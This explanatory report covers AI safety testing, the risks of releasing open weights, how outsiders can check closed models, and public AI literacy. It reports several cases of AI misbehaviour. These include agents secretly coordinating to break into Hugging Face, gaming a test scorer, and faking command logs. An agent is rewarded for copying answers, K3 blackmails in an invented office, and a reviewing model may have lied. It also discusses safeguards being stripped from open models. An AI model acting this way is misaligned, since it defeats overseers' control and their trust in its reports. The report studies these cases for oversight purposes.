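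The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers had built in. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary, partly because K3's hosting setup limited which tests they could run.

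### Whether the model refuses

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of these tests. The US models ran with their safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, so that refusals would not lower their scores. A model that could solve half of a set of tasks but refused 80% of them would score only about 10%.

The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps therefore reflects a difference in capability. It doesn't show which model would be more useful to a criminal, who could use K3's full ability but might get a refusal from the public version of a stronger closed model. To compare the models' usefulness to criminals, testers would have to repeat the attack on the public versions and let people try to get round the refusals.

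According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

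More refusals don't always mean a safer product. Security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and researchers need much of the same biology as a person planning harm. A refusal rate on tasks like these is informative only next to the rate on plainly harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless.

Counting how often a model refuses plain requests measures its propensity, or how it tends to behave, but doesn't show whether its safeguards hold against someone who rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or, with open weights, changes the model. GLM-5.2 doesn't need this further test because its safeguards never stopped the plain requests.

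Some tests of propensity look for harmful acts that nobody requested, such as blackmail in an invented office. Agarwal's audit of K3 found very different blackmail rates in two configurations. It also tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro under the same rules in the same period, which helps a reader see whether K3 is unusual or whether the scenario leads most models to blackmail. The comparison can't show how often K3 would blackmail someone in a real office, especially since K3 often produced text stating that it was in a test.

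### A trial with 153 novices

Models outscore experts on several written biology tests, including tests of how to fix a failed experiment. These tests don't measure whether models help an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They tried to learn five skills, which together model how a specialist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the web but no AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The people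 who marked the results didn't know who had used AI.

The researchers had named their main measure in advance, which was how many people would complete all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters: all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Result: all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Result: keeping cells alive and growing, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

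The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but a difference of one person means nothing. Its lead in growing cells was a larger difference. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard for a significant result. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the lead met that standard.

News reports could fairly say that the trial found no significant effect on the main measure, but this doesn't show that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate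 from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. That range includes both a lower chance of success and more than double the chance. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis, but it still makes very large effects on such tasks unlikely.

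The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give. Within each task, a person had to finish the early steps to reach the later ones, so the comparisons largely count the same people again.

Models that beat experts on written tests may have helped so little because the participants didn't know enough to ask the right questions or notice wrong answers. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques that are hard to explain in text.

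### Why the trial doesn't settle the question for later models

Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and developers have since released several more generations. Newer systems may make fewer of the errors that held participants back. Hong and colleagues point to biology tools released since the trial that greatly reduce mistakes in genetic sequences. People are also getting more practice with AI, and someone with a real goal might prepare for longer than the four hours of AI training participants received. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

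Other features of the trial could make AI look more helpful than it would be in practice. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Those steps would stop many novices even with a model's help. The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist would be better at spotting wrong answers and might get more out of the same model, but might also need it less.

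Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers that might prefer a reassuring result, funded the study. Both were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Registering the main measure in advance also made it harder to pick a convenient one afterwards.

Companies have the same trouble interpreting their own tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. "Could not rule out" describes the limits of the tests and doesn't mean that anyone found such help. Adding safeguards is still reasonable when the possible harm is very large and the tests are weak.

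### What open release changes

The developer of a closed model can respond to a bad test result after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the weights, monitor their use, or stop people from switching off any filter that comes with the model or training it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

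Casper and colleagues write that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Further training for a harmless purpose also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident.

A safety test of the published weights covers only one of the versions that people will use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how a model may pass its tests and then have many descendants, or modified copies, that would have failed them. Nothing requires anyone to test those copies before people use them.

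Modified models can pose a risk even if few people have the skill to make them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework, by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like those of a model developer. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download. The hardware that the largest models need offers some protection, but people can rent it or use a hosting company, which can monitor its own customers.

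Removing dangerous material from the training data may survive modification better than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material and users can't unlock it by removing a refusal. Casper and colleagues report good results from this approach in biology, but say it didn't work in a test on gpt-oss. A model without the knowledge may also still be able to use a dangerous document that someone gives it, so a claim that a model "doesn't know" something needs to be tested with the model able to search and read.

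Claims that a safeguard resists tampering also need outside tests. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report that their safeguards survive extensive retraining, but other researchers usually break them with much less work. This can happen even when inventors report honestly, because they can test only the attacks they think of, and one missed attack is enough to break a safeguard.

### Testing the worst case

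Developers can test a model's worst-case risks before publishing its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking, then compared this version with other models. This approach addresses both capability and marginal risk.

The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger protections. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with existing open-weight models but didn't substantially advance it, and OpenAI published the weights.

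The result depends on how hard OpenAI tried. The company has more skill and computing power than almost any attacker, so its attempt was a good estimate of the worst case in August 2025. But the weights stay public, and people may later find better ways to modify them or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI called its report a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model.

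METR, an outside organization, reviewed the method OpenAI used to test whether gpt-oss-120b could reach the "High" level after such training, and OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper (METR, 2025). METR didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review supports the method more than the decision to release them.

Few developers of open-weight models publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with a reported test of this kind before release. A 2026 review for the research institute RAND by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, examined how 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 were tested. Only one family met all four of the criteria the review proposes for such models, and most met none. Casper also helped write the review,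 so the two findings aren't independent. Because so few developers report these tests, readers usually have no evidence about how modified versions behave. This doesn't show that the models are dangerous, since many open-weight models are too weak to add much risk.

Governments could fill some of this gap. But the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). CAISI does test some of them, including Moonshot's K3, but Moonshot was free to ignore the results.

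### Whether open release makes AI safer

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter in favour of open weights. The letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security." Many signatories sell open-weight models, or the chips and services that run them.

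Casper and colleagues stress the risks but don't call for a ban, and they list research and a wider spread of power among the benefits of open weights. The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides mostly agree about the effects of releasing weights but disagree about how much to value the safety benefits.

The letter's main argument is that more people can find and fix problems in an open model, as they do in open source software. The claim about finding problems is well supported. Outsiders exposed the inflated scores of Reflection 70B because they could download it, and Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek R1's release made new independent safety research possible. Fixing problems is harder. Users want the repaired version of a web browser because the flaw endangers them. A better safeguard in a model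 protects other people from the user, so someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old copy. The comparison with software works for errors and biases that users want fixed, but not for deliberate misuse.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Open weights help some defenders, such as a hospital that can't send its data to an outside company or a small firm that isn't on Anthropic's list for Mythos. They also help attackers, and the Firefox result shows that the outcome can depend on speed. An attacker needs one working attack before the update arrives, while the defender has to get the update to every user. The tests of K3 and GLM-5.3 measured attacks but not how much the same models would speed up repairs. AISLE's confirmed discoveries show that AI can help defenders a good deal, but they come from a company's whole system. This evidence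 doesn't show which side gains more.

The letter is right that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. Thieves can steal the weights, users can get around the safeguards, and outsiders may not notice when something goes wrong. Some developers of closed models also let customers train a model further, and researchers have used such services to remove its safeguards. But the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice misuse and cut off access. These weaknesses are a reason for more outside scrutiny of closed models, but they don't show that publishing the weights would reduce misuse.

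The letter calls for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" rather than on the assumption that closed systems are safer. One such harm has already been demonstrated. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A rare disaster such as an engineered epidemic would be demonstrated only when it happened, and by then nobody could withdraw the weights. But a rule based only on imagined harms could block almost any release. Tests of worst-case capability and uplift can provide evidence while avoiding both problems, but they have to be done before release.

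The best argument for publishing a particular model is often that its marginal risk is low, because people can already download something just as capable. K3's marginal risk depends on which models it is compared with. It was better at hacking than the best open-weight model of June 2026, so its release added some risk. It was much worse at hacking than the leading closed models, but their safeguards may prevent many criminals from using them for it.

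Small additions can also build up. In the invented example at the start, 30 people succeeded with existing models and a new one raised this to 33. If ten releases each added 10% to the number before, about 78 people would succeed, although every developer could truthfully say that its release added only 10%. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the total as well as each step. The same capability does less damage if defences improve in the meantime, for instance if companies that make DNA to order screen their orders.

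Withholding a model's weights may achieve little if another developer soon publishes a similar model. AISI estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones. Withholding weights then gives defenders extra time, which helps only if they use it.

Developers can release a model in stages rather than publish everything at once or nothing at all. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, in an account that comes partly from Z.ai itself. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a programming interface, and Z.ai published the weights last, after it had finished its safety tests. The stages gave outsiders a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still change its plans. But the finished model was still able to attack Firefox, and Z.ai can't recall the weights now that they are published.

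## What outsiders can check about closed models

The most capable models are closed, and developers keep some of them for internal use. Copies of one such model drove a hacking attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so outsiders could not download it or pay to use it. Most of what the public learns about closed models comes through six channels, and the developer has some control over nearly all of them.

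| Channel | Who chooses the tests or questions | Who sees the full results | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The developer | Unflattering tests, and the details needed to repeat the others |
| Paid access through a programming interface | The outside tester | The outside tester | The weights, the filters and any unreleased model |
| Invited evaluators | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | Both of them | Whatever the agreement lets the developer remove |
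| Government testing | Officials | Officials, and usually the developer | The results, and sometimes the rules |
| Incident investigation | Often the developer, which sets the dates and the questions | The developer and the investigators | Trade secrets, and anything outside the agreed questions |
| Legal disclosure | Legislators, prosecutors or courts | The authority that receives it | Reports that the law keeps confidential |

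### System cards and the Transparency Index

The developer picks the tests for a system card, runs them and decides which results to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers usually report some tests of a model's abilities and risks but often leave out what others would need to repeat them. None of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so someone reading a system card can't rule out that the model had seen the questions in training. But the card does give specific figures, which a tester with paid access can try to reproduce.

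The index measures how much companies disclose. Wan and colleagues wrote 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, they searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

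The final average was 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary.

| Company | Weights of its main model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Public | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Public | 66 |
| DeepSeek | Public | 32 |
| Alibaba | Public | 26 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba scored low because publishing the weights earns only one point directly. Most of the other points depend on information that isn't in the weight files, such as where the training data came from. Wan and colleagues' group averages imply an average score of about 50 for the five open-weight developers and about 35 for the eight closed ones. IBM accounts for much of that gap. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the closed companies.

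The index gives points for disclosing a figure and doesn't check it, so a high score doesn't show that a company's statements are true. Outsiders may still be able to check a lot about a low-scoring company's model. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's model and test it, whatever the company says about itself.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this isn't clear evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers made the test harder and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

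### Testing through a paid account

Anyone who pays for access to a closed model's programming interface can choose the questions and publish the answers without asking the developer. Many independent benchmark scores for closed models come from this kind of access. But testers have to accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, even though such attempts are needed to find out whether the safeguards work. The developer can also cut off a tester's access, as OpenAI did to Agarwal during the audit of Kimi K3.

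In 2024 Shayne Longpre, who later worked on the index, and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for such work. Developers would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. The index now includes an indicator for whether a company publishes its policy on legal action against such testers. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions.

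These promises have limits. A company can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring a case. A criminal can also claim to be a researcher, and an automatic filter can't tell the two apart if they send identical requests. A university could vouch for researchers in advance, but this would leave out capable people who don't work for one.

### Invited evaluators

OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose.

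OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. That part of METR's conclusion depends on OpenAI having answered truthfully. Specific written answers are still useful, because a later leak or lawsuit could reveal whether they were false.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR got much deeper access after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported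 these findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| What OpenAI provided | What OpenAI limited or ruled out |
|---|---|
| Six days in its offices, after first planning two | Questions beyond seven that the two sides agreed |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their raw reasoning | Events before 26 June or after 13 July |
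| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged | Use of the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Conversations with nine of its researchers | Direct access to data on its systems |
| About $400,000 worth of free use of its models | More than thirty raw excerpts of reasoning in the public report |

An invited evaluator may see only the evidence that suits the company. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a larger one, selected by a simple search for the main message board's address. To check the new set, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This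 is good evidence that the transcripts were nearly complete, although OpenAI had also supplied the list of messages.

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They couldn't read them all, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied.

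OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR protected itself by agreeing in advance that it could describe the terms of its access, and by stating on the first page whether OpenAI had cut anything important without a note in the text. The report marks several cuts, including one about how OpenAI trained the main model. METR received free use of models but no other payment. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

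Some readers thought these terms too restrictive. On the online forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, since METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that a law could require this after serious incidents. Others replied that the report was much better than having only the company's account. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company's right to redact didn't make it a whitewash. The narrow scope is a bigger problem, because readers can't tell what a wider investigation would have found.

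How the behaviour arose in training was important but outside the scope. OpenAI covered it in its own report, published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI found that its training may have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. In one case, an agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and still received a reward. The admission is more believable because it reflects badly on OpenAI. But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so no outsider has confirmed that the account is complete.

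### Government tests that the public can't see

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing leading AI models. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

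In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things: the text of the framework, the terms for companies that join a related information-sharing scheme, the names of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal basis for the framework and the scheme. At the end of October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the non-profit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the 30 records it withheld, which total 60 pages. The government withheld the seven-page framework under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

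Governments have good reasons to keep some of their tests secret. Published questions about weapons could help people build them, and developers could train their models on the questions. These reasons apply less clearly to the rules of the scheme, such as which models it covers and what happens after a bad result. Since the public can't read the seven pages, outsiders can't judge how much of them is sensitive.

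CAISI has published detailed results for several open-weight models, but for closed American models, the public can't even read the rules of the White House scheme. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that the government has tested its model, unless someone publishes what the testers asked and found.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models whose training took more than 100 trillion trillion operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), developers must give some information to the public and other information to the state.

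| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Its framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public |
| For each new model it makes available, a summary of its risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part | The public |
| Summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | The state, in confidence |
| Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The authorities, with a yearly anonymised summary for legislators from 2027 |

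A system card can serve as the public report on a new model. The developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. A company could comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. Losing that protection could affect outside testers hired by a developer.

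Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime. One example of its limits is the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face attack, agents faked some records of their commands to fool the scorer, but Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. It is debatable whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack.

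*California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that under the European Union's AI Act developers make disclosures similar to California's, but to regulators rather than to the public. The Act does require a public summary of the training data, and it lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 36 trillion trillion, which is above this threshold but below California's.

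The EU's July 2025 code of practice helps companies comply with the AI Act but is voluntary (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Companies that signed it scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index. This doesn't show that the code made them more open, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Since January 2026, a separate California law has required generative AI developers to post documentation about their training data, according to CalMatters' legislative digest. The index covers models from May 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether this law has helped.

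Prosecutors can obtain documents that no disclosure law covers. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, over the Hugging Face attack. The public sees such evidence only if the prosecutor publishes it or uses it in open court.

### Models that never go on sale

Most of these channels work poorly for a model that the developer uses only internally. Outsiders can't buy access to it, and the Transparency Index scores only each company's main released model. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a model available to others, so it doesn't require one for an internal model. An earlier version of the law would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but under the final version developers send summaries to the state in confidence.

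The public therefore depends mainly on what the company chooses to announce and on incidents too big to hide. In the Hugging Face case, even METR couldn't ask the main model any questions.

### Does public trust require public release?

Ai2, the maker of Olmo, writes that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence instead of relying only on the developer's assurances. James Landay told Stanford HAI that people need the data and code as well as the weights to decide whether to trust a model. The argument has four premises:

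1. People have good reason to trust an important claim about a model only if someone independent of the developer has checked it.
2. A thorough check requires the weights and, for some claims, the training data and code.
3. A checker is independent only if the developer can't choose the checker, limit the questions or edit the findings.
4. Only public release guarantees that such checkers exist.

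If all four are true, the public can't have good reason to trust important claims about closed models.

Closed developers seem to accept the need for some outside checking, since they invite evaluators in, but they dispute how much they have to hand over. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR's excerpts of raw reasoning. Developers also cite security, and outsiders often can't tell which reason explains a particular omission. OpenAI published gpt-oss and signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but it keeps its strongest models closed.

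The security objection is that publishing a dangerous model's weights to check it would also give the model to criminals. For this reason, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts open weights for weaker models but not for the most capable ones. Ai2's examples don't answer the objection, because they are studies of Olmo, which is much less capable than the leading closed models. Landay replies that closed models aren't inherently safer, and the July letter makes the same point, but this supports better inspection of closed models more than publishing their weights.

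Theft is a related worry, because every extra person or computer with access to the weights gives thieves another opportunity. The objection therefore applies to sharing weights with auditors as well as to publishing them. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did, where the developer controls the building, the computers and the length of the visit.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also suggests that a small group with the right records can learn more than thousands of people with a model's weights. The prototype's weights wouldn't have shown what hundreds of its copies did in July. To find that out, METR needed the transcripts, the messages and the chance to question staff. Few members of the public could have used such material even if OpenAI had published it, because the analysis took about $400,000 worth of computing.

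But a small group can also make mistakes that nobody else can catch. Narayanan and Kapoor found the fault in the prime-number test of GPT-4, a closed model, without needing its weights, because the researchers had published their questions and the model's answers. Developers could publish much more such evidence, including test questions, complete answers and marks, without releasing a model. Some of it would have to stay private, especially in tests of weapons or hacking, but most benchmark results carry no such risk.

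The argument's weakest premise is that only public release can guarantee independent checkers. Financial auditors and drug regulators work with confidential records, but their authority comes from law, not from the goodwill of the company they are checking. A law could likewise let AI investigators choose their own questions and dates and publish their findings. METR's investigation had no such legal backing. The argument is still a good reason not to rely on checkers when the developer can select them, restrict their work and edit their findings.

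People who favour controlled access want to build such a system. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, rather than developers, decide who may use which models. Vetted organisations could use the strongest models under supervision, with every use recorded, and auditors would have guaranteed access. Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a model openly once there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. They point out that outsiders currently cannot verify whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, so this approach would also need independent evaluators.

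Controlled access leaves open who does the vetting. Landay objects to a few companies deciding who gets to use powerful AI, but a regulator could also favour friendly organisations or exclude critics. The public could watch for such bias if the regulator published its criteria, the names of the organisations it approved and its reasons for rejecting others. The White House has so far withheld the names of the "trusted partners" in its framework.

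## What non-specialists know about AI, and how they can decide whom to believe

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. This figure and those below come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), in which the education researcher Punya Mishra calculated them from the survey's public data.

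| Question | Best answer | Chose it | Most popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote down rules (33%) |
| What is a chatbot doing when it answers? | Guessing which words come next | 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
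| What is an AI "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

Someone who pictures a chatbot as a database may expect every answer to be a stored fact. Mishra suspects that this belief explains much misplaced trust in chatbots, though these questions didn't measure trust. Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the belief. Among regular users, 27% knew what a chatbot does when it answers, about the same as everyone else.

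Some of the wrong answers are partly true. A chatbot with a search engine does look things up, and developers do train models on answers that people have written. A respondent thinking of the whole product, rather than the language model inside it, could reasonably have chosen the database answer. The survey may therefore make people look a little more confused than they are.

### Tests with right and wrong answers

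Most questionnaires on AI literacy have people rate their own knowledge. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, cite a review that found 13 such questionnaires and only three that tested what people knew. Researchers have since written more tests. The Scale of Artificial Intelligence Literacy for All (SAIL4ALL) is meant for adults in general. According to *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026), its 56 items cover what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it.

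The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) is for university students. Jin and colleagues wrote 25 multiple-choice questions, tried them on 200 students, and dropped five that did little to separate high scorers from low ones. The table shows shortened versions of four of the remaining 20.

| Question | Right answer | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| What is generative AI? | AI that creates new content after learning from existing data | 89% |
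| An AI tool has summarised a research paper. What should you do next? | Check the summary against the paper | 72% |
| What is a token? | A unit of text, such as a word or part of a word | 57% |
| How does a large language model produce text? | It predicts the next word from the words before it | 27% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would average 25%. The students scored barely above that on the question about how a language model produces text, and the American adults did about as badly on a similar question.

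Like AI benchmarks, these tests can have questionable answer keys. One GLAT question is whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately. The expected answer seems to be yes, because the model's training data may be out of date. But many chatbots can now search the web, and a student who knows this might answer no and be marked wrong. Another question is whether society should restrict what generative AI produces. The options include preventing harmful content and leaving users free to see everything. The test credits only one answer, although the question is partly political.

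Jin and colleagues also compared GLAT with self-ratings by giving 83 students with a healthcare background both the test and a questionnaire on their skill with ChatGPT. The students then interpreted charts of nurses at work, first alone and later with a chatbot. GLAT scores predicted performance with the chatbot better than the self-ratings did, after allowing for how well each student did alone and how well they read charts in general. This was one small study of one task, so the size of the difference may not be the same elsewhere, but it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how well they understand AI.

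### Overconfidence

People can also misjudge how well they do when they use AI. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They got about 13 right, three more than people in earlier research who worked without AI, but they guessed they had got about 17. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results.

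People who scored higher on AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Those who reported more technical knowledge were more confident but no more precise. The researchers measured literacy with SNAIL, a questionnaire on which people rate themselves, so these results may reflect a general tendency to overrate oneself rather than show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Someone with that tendency would claim to know a lot about AI and also expect a high score on the problems. The study can't separate the two explanations, and researchers would need an objective test such as GLAT to try to separate them.

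People aren't always overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, their predictions were too low, by 0.9 questions in the group that had no AI and by 0.5 in the group that had an ordinary AI assistant. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The tasks were different from those Fernandes and colleagues used, so this doesn't refute their finding, but we can't assume that their four-point error applies to everything people do with AI.

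### Who is most open to AI

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it or more interested in doing so. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) combined data from many countries with six further studies.

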